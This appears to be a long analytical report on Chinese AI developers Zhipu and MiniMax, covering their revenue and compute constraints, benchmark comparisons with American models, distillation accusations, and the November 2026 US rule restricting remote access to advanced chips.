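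At first-half rates of spending, the new money would cover Zhipu's research for more than six years and MiniMax's for almost three and a half, though both plan to spend faster. Still, after July the main limit on how much compute they could use was probably the supply of chips rather than the money to rent them. In January, money may have been the main limit for Zhipu, whose share sale would have paid for less than a year of research.

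MiniMax also sought to change the limits on its spending with Alibaba, its shareholder and cloud supplier. Hong Kong's rules require annual limits on such dealings between a listed company and a major shareholder. In *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), dated 26 August, MiniMax asked its other shareholders to approve new limits on purchases from Alibaba Cloud through 2028. It had set the previous limits only eight months earlier, so its plans for computing power had probably changed quickly. Its unpaid bills to suppliers, which it linked to costs such as cloud services, had also almost tripled in six months to US$170 million.

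### Results since the listings

The table compares revenue and gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. Computing power is usually the largest of those costs for a developer that serves its own customers.

| | Zhipu, 2025 | Zhipu, first half of 2026 | MiniMax, 2025 | MiniMax, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | RMB724 million | RMB954 million | US$79.0 million | US$116.6 million |
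| Growth from a year earlier | 132% | 400% | 159% | 283% |
| Gross margin | 41% | 26.4% | About 25% | 17.9% |
| Gross margin a year earlier | 56% | 50.0% | About 12% | 12.1% |

The 25% figure for MiniMax is an estimate. Stock Analysis' *MiniMax Group Earnings Call Transcripts* reports that the company's gross profit grew 437% in 2025 and that its gross margin was about 12% in 2024.

Both companies earned more revenue in six months than in the whole of 2025, so the chip shortage did not stop them from growing. It may still have limited Zhipu's sales, even though the company's revenue grew by about 400%. Zhipu's revenue of RMB954 million was 29% below the RMB1.35 billion forecast cited in JRJ's *智谱上半年营收9.539亿元 同比增长约400%* (2026).

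Zhipu's revenue was lower than forecast, but its gross margin was 26.4%, slightly above the roughly 25% the forecast implied. This fits a company that ran out of capacity. If scarce chips had mainly raised its costs, revenue would probably have been close to the forecast and the margin lower. This is only modest evidence, because the forecast may have been too optimistic. Zhipu's operating loss was RMB780 million smaller than expected even though it earned less gross profit, so it must have spent less than forecasters assumed, perhaps because it could not rent all the chips it wanted.

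Zhipu's overall margin fell from 50% in the first half of 2025 to 26.4%, even though its cloud business went from a small gross loss to a margin of 24.6%. The overall margin fell because cloud services, where Zhipu pays for the computing power, rose from 15% of its revenue to 87%, while sales of models that run on customers' own machines fell by a fifth. If both businesses had kept their earlier margins, this shift would have cut the overall margin to about 8%. Zhipu attributed the improvement in its cloud margin to higher prices, larger volumes and cheaper inference.

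The same shift made Zhipu much more dependent on chips than it was when it listed. In the first half of 2025, customers who ran its models on their own hardware brought in 85% of its revenue, and serving the others took only about 3% of its spending on compute. In the first half of 2026, serving customers took about a quarter. That estimate compares the cloud business's direct costs of RMB622 million with total compute spending of around RMB2.3 billion. Total spending must have roughly doubled from a year earlier, because API revenue rose 28-fold while Zhipu reported that API revenue per yuan spent on compute rose about 14-fold. Lin Junyang's complaint in January that delivery left too little compute for research did not apply to Zhipu at the time, but was beginning to by the middle of the year.

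Zhipu has not cut its research budget to serve these customers. Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) pointed out that the budget rose by about RMB540 million, more than three times the increase in gross profit. Zhipu's adjusted loss grew from RMB1.75 billion to RMB1.96 billion, but fell from 9.2 yuan to 2.1 yuan per yuan of revenue.

MiniMax's margin improved from 12.1% to 17.9% over the year, which the company attributed to more efficient infrastructure. But the estimate for 2025 implies a margin of about a third in the second half of that year, so the margin then fell by almost half to reach 17.9%. More expensive computing power, lower prices or a change in what customers bought could have caused that fall. MiniMax's adjusted loss more than doubled to US$293 million, mostly because of research spending. The published evidence on MiniMax points to high costs more than to lost sales.

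Revenue grew faster at both companies over the summer. Both report "annualised" revenue, which in Zhipu's case is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. MiniMax's annualised revenue rose from US$300 million around the end of May (Asia Tech Review, *MiniMax reports big growth as it plans Mainland China listing*) to US$800 million in August (Caixin, *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元*, 2026). Zhipu's rose from US$1 billion in early July to US$1.6 billion in August. Zhipu earned around RMB900 million in August alone, almost as much as in January to June combined. These figures can fall as quickly as they rise, because many customers pay by the token and can leave at any time.

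Zhipu also opened its Coding Plan to everyone in August and ran a new model on its large cluster of Chinese chips. It released GLM-5.3 the same month, so the better model may explain some of the increase. But such a large increase just as Zhipu lifted its restrictions suggests that it had lost sales earlier in the year because of the shortage, and that many of those customers were still willing to buy once it had the chips to serve them.

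## Is the gap with American models widening?

Zhipu lost customers in early 2026 because of the chip shortage, but Tang Jie's warning in January was about quality, that Chinese models might be falling further behind American ones. Several organisations have since measured the gap. Most of their estimates put leading Chinese models four to eight months behind, though the tests chosen by one Chinese developer implied a gap of only two months. The estimates differ mainly because the evaluators chose different tests and counted the months differently.

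### Scores, months and unreleased models

The simplest measure of the gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same test, or benchmark. It varies enormously from test to test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, ran nine tests on Zhipu's GLM-5.2 after its release on 16 June 2026. These scores, in percent, come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026):

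| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building cyberattacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

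GLM-5.2 kept up in school mathematics but trailed the best American model by 38 points on PortBench, a test of rewriting programs. All four models scored close to 100% on the mathematics test, so it is now too easy to separate them. Developers can also tune a model to well-known public tests, and the questions sometimes leak into its training data. PortBench is probably a better guide to the gap because CAISI keeps it private.

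The smallest published gap is based on user votes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the distance between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely", and Caixin Global (2026) gave the remaining difference as 2.7%. The figure compares ratings on Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to their question and pick the better one. The top models have ratings of around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points. On Arena's scale, a 40-point lead means people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

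The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the gap to 1.6% without changing any model. Many of the questions on Arena are also easy enough for both models to answer well. Even so, the previous year's report had put the gap at 1.7%, so it had grown slightly on Stanford's measure.

Evaluators can instead measure the gap in months by comparing a Chinese model's release date with that of the American model it roughly matches. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so GLM-5.2 was about six months behind.

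A lag in months depends on how fast American models are improving. A model eight points behind is eight months behind if the leaders gain one point a month, but four months behind if they gain two. If American progress speeds up, the gap in points can grow while the gap in months stays the same.

The lag also rises and falls with the release calendar. It grows between Chinese releases as the best Chinese model ages, and a new model can then cut it by several months in a day. An estimate made just before a big release can therefore look much worse than one made just after it.

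Most comparisons leave out models that developers have not released to the public, which can understate the gap. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, including CAISI, which tested it. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind GPT-5.5, the better of the two public American models in the table, but 36 points behind Mythos Preview. On PortBench, including Mythos Preview barely changed the gap, because GPT-5.5 scored almost as well.

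### How evaluators combine many tests

To express a gap in months, an evaluator first needs a single score for each model. CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task that best fit all the results, giving each field, such as mathematics or cybersecurity, equal weight. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then converts abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. Tasks that every model solves have almost no effect on the comparison.

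CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested by May, 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. A 460-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

CAISI found DeepSeek's model about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance, so it could not have dropped the ones on which the Chinese model did well. But CAISI chose the tests itself, and it is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls on chips.

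The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks in a similar way to produce its Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150.

### The gap in January and afterwards

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Its scores up to December 2025 are better evidence for Tang's remark than anything in his speech. In July 2025, the best Chinese model, from Alibaba's Qwen series, scored about 145 and the best American one about 147. By December, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154, while the best Chinese score was still about 145, although Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek had all released new models.

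The gap had grown from two points to almost nine in the half-year before Tang spoke. Each score has a margin of error of roughly three points, so the July gap could have been chance, but the December gap probably was not. OpenAI had reached about 145 in April 2025, so the best Chinese models were three or four months behind in July and almost nine months behind when Tang spoke.

New Chinese models then stopped the gap from growing. In May, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, since January. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 were mostly Chinese, so this roughly compares the two countries. The lag was slightly larger than the three months Epoch had found in October 2025 (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*).

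CAISI's estimate of how far the best Chinese model lags behind American models fell from eight months in April to six in June, but the tests changed in between. The results for GLM-5.2 do not include ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which DeepSeek's model scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. On the seven tests outside cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of DeepSeek's model. If CAISI had judged these two Chinese models equally capable, GLM-5.2 would have been ten months behind instead of six. The apparent improvement therefore depends on small differences in scores and on GLM-5.2's better results in cybersecurity.

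Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the gap had narrowed more clearly in cybersecurity. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's model matched one from five months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July, did well on general tests but fell far behind the best American models in cyberattack tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ranked it third on its general index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In Moonshot's own results, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never gained full control of the target in 41 ExploitBench tasks, whereas the best American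 models did so in about 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese against American, points | 2 (July 2025) | 9 (December 2025) | Wider |
| Edwards and Emberson, open against closed, months | 3 (October 2025) | 4 (January to May 2026) | Slightly wider |
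| CAISI, all subjects, months | 8 (April 2026) | 6 (June 2026) | Narrower, but on different tests |
| AISI, cyber tasks, months | 6 to 10 (2025) | 4 to 5 (first half of 2026) | Narrower |
| Stanford HAI, Arena ratings | 1.7% (early 2025) | 2.7% (early 2026) | Slightly wider |

Tang was probably right about the months before his speech. His claim was less accurate as a forecast for the first half of 2026, since the lag in months stayed roughly steady overall and shrank in cybersecurity.

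The gap may have grown again in the autumn. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 on Epoch's index. By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A Chinese model would have to match Fable 5.1 to be only eight points behind. Kimi K3 ranked below the older Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's index in July, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August, was not stronger than Fable 5 across the board. Unless a newer Chinese model has made up the difference, the gap in points was probably wider in November than in the spring.

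Coding performance may matter more to Zhipu's shareholders than a general index, because coding brings in most of the company's new revenue. Zhipu was closer to the leaders in coding. KrASIA reported that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult software projects, while GLM-5.2 ranked fifth. Customers who pay by the token may accept the second-ranked model at a much lower price.

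The estimates are less informative about MiniMax because they rely mainly on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. If those were the best Chinese models, MiniMax was at least as far behind. But its consumer apps also depend on video generation and fictional characters, which none of these tests covers.

### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic published a comparison that seemed to show China catching up quickly. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete cyberattacks without human help. Abdullahi (2026) summed up the result in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* as GLM-5.3 coming close to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August,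 so the lag was about four months.

Epoch's figure for the same model is larger but may describe the same result. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch's newsletter reported the finding in late October, and six to seven months before that is about April, when Mythos Preview was released. Anthropic's figure of four months is the time between the two models' releases, whereas Epoch's also seems to include the two months after GLM-5.3 came out.

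A four-month lag in cyberattack skill is weak evidence about Chinese models in general. Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 specifically for this skill by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.2, the same model before this extra training, scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. A developer can evidently improve one skill a great deal in the two months between releases, so the model may not have improved as much at law or biology.

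GLM-5.3 also showed this skill in practice. In a controlled test by Epoch, it built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about US$1,000 each, Bogaart and colleagues reported. It still trailed the leading models. The security firm Irregular found that it completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

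Mythos Preview is also an awkward standard for measuring a lag, because it was unusually good at cybersecurity for its date. Epoch AI estimated in June that it was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in that skill, with three to 13 months plausible. On that trend, American models would have reached its level around November 2026. A Chinese model that came near it in August was four months behind Anthropic but still ahead of the earlier trend for leading American models.

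The restricted release makes the comparison harder still. Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview for some time before announcing it, so a lag counted from the end of its training would be longer than four months. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, Anthropic's partners were already using a successor, Mythos 5, according to the company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

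Anthropic released Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, to the public in June. But it blocked many cybersecurity questions and passed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Anthropic Offers Mythos Upgrade for Cyber Partners and a ‘Safe’ Version* (2026). Members of the public may therefore have got more help with cybersecurity from GLM-5.3 than from Claude, even though Anthropic had the stronger model. Axios reported that in Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 at finding known vulnerabilities, but the blocks may have lowered Fable 5's score. CAISI avoided this problem by testing American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off.

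### Distillation

Some of the catching up may have come from distilling American models. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions or tasks, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. For coding, the answers can include every step of a long task, such as which files the model read and how it corrected its mistakes.

Distillation can save a lot of compute. Suppose a developer wants to train its model on successful attempts at a difficult task, but the model succeeds only once in 50 tries. It has to generate about 50 attempts to get one useful example. A stronger model that succeeds half the time needs only about two attempts, and those run on someone else's chips.

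Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to train rival models.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, which it said had focused on coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The February accusation did not name Zhipu.

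OpenAI made a similar complaint against DeepSeek the same month, in a memo to a US House of Representatives committee. It had first said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. DeepSeek's researchers later told reviewers at the journal *Nature* that their R1 model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI, but accepted that its training text, collected from the web, could contain answers generated by other companies' models.

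MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek did not immediately comment on Anthropic's accusation. Critics, including Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, said Anthropic had itself taken other people's work for training. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay US$1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The settlement has no bearing on whether MiniMax distilled Claude, though it may make Anthropic's complaint look hypocritical.

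Anthropic's figures are detailed, and the company could see the traffic on its own service. But it competes with the developers it accused and supports tighter export controls, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Many of the exchanges might have served other purposes, such as comparing models or ordinary programming. Outsiders cannot check how MiniMax used the answers.

Thirteen million exchanges are a small amount of training data but could still be valuable. If they averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would total 65 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text Zhipu used to train GLM-5. They would cost about US$1.6 million at the US$25 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with the US$297 million MiniMax spent on research in the first half of 2026. So little text would add hardly any general knowledge, but used late in training, when a model learns how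 to carry out tasks, it might replace a large amount of expensive trial and error.

If Chinese developers rely on distillation, which means training on another model's answers, the warning about compute is weaker in that a developer short of chips can benefit from an American developer's training. But the dependence adds to the risk, because the developer needs continued access to the American model, and its owner can restrict that access without a new US government rule. Anthropic had already announced measures against suspected distillation when it launched Fable 5. It also argued that distillation does not make export controls useless, because a developer still needs chips to train on the answers.

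Distillation would also tend to keep a developer behind. The developer cannot start until it has access to the stronger model, and it then needs time to collect answers, train and test. One would expect this process to produce a steady lag of a few months, although copying published methods would produce the same pattern.

GLM-5.3 is some evidence that Chinese developers can catch up without relying on distillation alone. Within about four months, it came close to matching Mythos Preview's ability to build cyberattacks. Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations, so Zhipu could hardly have sent it millions of questions. Zhipu might have learned general coding skills from public American models, but it probably had to develop much of its skill at building cyberattacks through its own training.

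### How much of the gap comes from compute?

If models depended on compute alone, Chinese developers would be much further behind. Bogaart and colleagues reported that about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. They also found that new capacity was growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, an industry with one-seventh of the compute is about 26 months behind in compute. The estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind, so something else has made up most of the difference. More efficient methods, published research and distillation could all have contributed.

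The seven-to-one ratio is lower than Lin Junyang's guess of 10 to 100 times. It is only a rough guide to what developers can use, since Chinese companies rent chips abroad and American customers outside the AI industry use some of the US capacity. A country can also have plenty of chips in total without any single developer having enough.

Estimates for individual models show the same pattern. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 100 times the training compute of the Qwen model Alibaba released that month, but Grok 4 scored only two points higher. GPT-5, released a month later, scored higher than Grok 4 with perhaps an eighth of its compute. The American figures are speculative because xAI and OpenAI do not publish them. Even if they are wrong by a factor of three, the size of the final training run explains little of the difference between these models.

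This comparison leaves out the experiments before each run, where Lin thought the shortage did the most harm. The estimates cannot separate that harm from the effects of having less money or taking fewer risks, so no one can yet say how many months of the gap are due to the chip shortage.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own Nvidia chips and gave it the maximum time to reason, so the six-month lag CAISI found was in the model itself and was not caused by Zhipu's shortage of chips for serving customers.

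A shortage of compute doesn't necessarily make the lag grow. If American and Chinese developers both increase their compute 2.5-fold every year, the ratio of American to Chinese compute stays at seven to one, and the delay it causes stays the same. The lag would grow if that ratio rose, for example because Chinese developers lost access to the American chips they rent in other countries.

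## Can Washington close the remaining routes to American chips?

Chinese developers could rent American chips in other countries without a US licence until 19 November 2026, when the Commerce Department began to restrict the practice. In January, Zhipu was on the Entity List, no Chinese company could freely import Nvidia's best chips, and the US government was making it easier to sell China the H200. Someone buying Zhipu or MiniMax shares that month could therefore argue that the worst of the export controls had already happened, but only by assuming that renting would stay legal.

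### US policy from May to November

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first clarified its rules for Chinese companies' own data centres abroad. Since November 2023 it had required a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company operated. After BIS abandoned the Biden administration's worldwide licensing framework in May 2025, exporters could not be sure that this requirement still applied. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that it did, which the legal commentary *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5* (2026) describes as closing an ambiguity. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company therefore still needed a licence to buy the chips.

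The guidance did not stop anyone from renting. BIS told genuine data-centre operators that they could continue activities that otherwise complied with its regulations.

Renting chips attracted more attention after Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model in July. By early August, a US agency was studying how Chinese developers legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. Later that month, Tom's Hardware reported in *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* that officials might show industry a draft rule as soon as September.

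The rule came out on 16 November, a few days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. Huang has since returned to his job. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The August reports show officials were already working on the rule, so the scandal may explain its timing but probably not its main idea.

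The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Investors trying to predict the next restriction can therefore learn less from BIS's past behaviour than they could in January.

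### How the November rule works

Renting had been legal because of how BIS defined an export. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network fell outside its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a company to get a licence to export advanced chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country if it knows that they will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies a "significant volume" of computing power. The requirement still applies to hardware, so it is not quite accurate to describe the rule as treating remote access as an export, as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that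 name, does. "Knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, so sellers cannot protect themselves by not asking.

A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The same rule applies to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. It also covers indirect access, so putting another cloud company between the data centre and the developer does not avoid it.

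The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, so a data centre could provide about 760 H200s or 330 of the newer B200s without a licence.

That is very little for training a large model. A run the size of GLM-5's would take 20 days on 10,000 H200s but almost nine months on 760. Small experiments would still be practical. At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H200s could train a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens in under two days.

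Serving customers is also easier to do in small amounts, because each request needs only a few chips. One server with eight H200s can hold a compressed copy of GLM-5, so 760 chips could run 95 copies. A developer that rented just under the limit at each of several sites could still exceed it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to the combined capacity of "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Large online services usually work this way. To avoid this, the developer would have to run its sites separately, and one might be overloaded while another had spare capacity.

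The limit also applies to chips that operators already own. If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the limit after it has received its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator might risk those restrictions if it needed no more American chips, but few data centres could stay competitive without new ones.

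BIS will judge applications case by case, a more lenient standard than the presumption of denial that Chinese companies face when they buy chips for their own data centres abroad. Licensing officers would still have an obvious reason to turn down an operator that named Zhipu as a customer.

The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to five countries where BIS thinks the chips are especially likely to be diverted: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. This applies whoever the final customer is. American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, so Microsoft or Amazon can still equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence. The exemption does not let them rent more than the limit to a Chinese company.

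BIS also exempted recommender systems, which choose which products or videos an online service shows. The exemption helps large groups such as ByteDance and Alibaba, but not companies whose main products are language models or generated video.

| Route to American chips | Before 19 November 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Importing H200s into China | Licence, case by case, but not for Zhipu | Not among the changes BIS listed |
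| Buying chips for a Chinese company's data centre abroad | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Renting more than about 760 H200s at a foreign site | No licence | Licence, case by case |
| Renting fewer at a foreign site | No licence | No licence for the rental, but new chips may need one in the five countries |
| Renting in the United States | No licence | No licence |

The last route is to keep the chips in the United States, so that they are never exported. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article for SemiAnalysis, note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad, though they expect Congress to pass further restrictions. A developer that moved its training to Texas would be relying on a loophole that American politicians already know about, and its machines would be within easy reach of American courts.

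The rule is "interim final", meaning it applies immediately, but BIS will consider comments submitted by 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster says companies should consider challenging the limit and the method of adding up linked data centres. BIS could still loosen or tighten both.

### Suppliers went further than the rule

Nvidia had started to limit Chinese rentals before the government did. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported on 9 November that the company wanted its cloud partners to do at least 51% of their business outside China. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, reported that after the rule came out, Nvidia warned customers they could be sued for serving Chinese clients.

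Companies that resell Nvidia's chips soon became stricter still. They reportedly told neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, that they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese customers. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, cited a CNBC report based on two people familiar with the matter.

The rules still allow a Chinese developer to rent 760 H200s without a licence, but it might not find a willing supplier. A neocloud that accepts a small Chinese customer earns a little extra rent but risks losing its supply of new chips. It also faces legal uncertainty over past rentals, as Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about their legality "contestable". Many operators would probably refuse Chinese customers even if BIS granted licences generously.

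Hardware shipments slowed as well. Nanos and colleagues cited a report by the South Korean business publication Chosun Biz that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. They also cited reports that banks had suspended loans for data centres with Chinese tenants. AIAIAI.FYI cites SemiAnalysis' estimate that US$12.58 billion of AI cloud business had been delayed or cancelled since the rule. That is more than 40 times what MiniMax spent on research in the first half of 2026, so most of it must have involved larger customers.

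Stan reported that owners had put thousands of B300s, among Nvidia's most advanced chips, up for sale, and that their rental prices had fallen by about 7% in a month as Asian data centres looked for American customers. The rule may therefore make computing power slightly cheaper for competitors of Zhipu and MiniMax.

### The delay to GLM-5.5

Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but might delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The sources blamed the loss of computing power abroad and new barriers to distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) says OpenAI and Anthropic are tightening their controls on distillation.

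The rule alone cannot explain much of this delay. It took effect on 19 November and gave existing customers until February, but a model due in November should have finished its main training run weeks earlier. Nvidia's limits on its partners, nervous suppliers or obstacles to distillation could all have caused problems before the rule took effect. Zhipu may also have been late for ordinary technical reasons, and blaming Washington would have been less embarrassing than admitting them.

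The rule's direct effect on Zhipu is also surprising, because every cloud supplier Zhipu disclosed before its listing was Chinese. Those suppliers may have rented chips abroad on its behalf, or bigger Chinese companies, expecting to lose their foreign capacity, may have started to outbid it for chips at home. Either way, Zhipu would be more exposed to a rule about foreign data centres than its list of suppliers suggests.

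Zhipu still released a new model, GLM-5.4, in November. Like GLM-5.3, it builds on an existing base model, so it took far less computing power than training a new one. Zhipu can probably keep its customers interested with such releases for a few more months. But the new base model it is counting on for growth needs the kind of large training run that the rule makes hardest to carry out abroad.

A longer interruption could delay new models. Moonshot forecasts that the gap between its major models could double to 12 months or more, in which case Kimi K4 would arrive around July 2027 instead of January. If each new model is four months behind the American leaders at release, and releases are six months apart, the lag grows to ten months before the next model and averages seven. With releases a year apart, it grows to 16 months and averages ten. Customers would notice the difference, even though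 Moonshot's researchers were as capable as before, unless another Chinese developer filled the gap in the meantime.

### MiniMax depends more on foreign data centres

MiniMax is not on the Entity List, which made it look safer than Zhipu in January. The November rule removes part of that advantage. Three of MiniMax's eight known cloud suppliers at the time of the listing were based or incorporated in Singapore, one of the five countries where new chips now need a licence. Because MiniMax is headquartered in Shanghai, it cannot avoid the limit by renting through a foreign subsidiary.

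MiniMax does not disclose how many chips it rents or where they are, but a rough estimate shows that the limit is low relative to its use. The company spent US$297 million on research in the first half of 2026. If 70% of that paid for computing power, the share Zhipu reported in 2025, and renting an H200 cost US$2 an hour, MiniMax was using about 24,000 H200s around the clock. A tenth of those chips at one foreign site would be three times the limit.

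MiniMax's Singapore-based suppliers would need licences by 17 February to continue at that scale. If they don't get them, MiniMax could ask Alibaba and its other Chinese suppliers for more computing power. But Alibaba faces the same restrictions abroad and needs chips for its own Qwen models.

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train their models in China and run them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That would suit MiniMax better than most, since it earns most of its revenue outside China and some foreign customers would hesitate to send their data to Chinese servers. But its large training runs would have to use whatever chips its Chinese suppliers could offer, and MiniMax has published much less than Zhipu about adapting its models to Chinese hardware.

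MiniMax could also let foreign cloud companies run its open-weight models for their own customers. The cloud companies would then arguably not be providing computing power "to or for" a Chinese company, but they would collect most of the revenue. If MiniMax took a share of that revenue, BIS might see the arrangement differently.

### Smuggled chips and supply inside China

Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China despite the controls. At one to two kilowatts per chip, that is between 750,000 and 1.5 million chips. By comparison, the cluster Zhipu was using in August had just over 100,000 Chinese chips.

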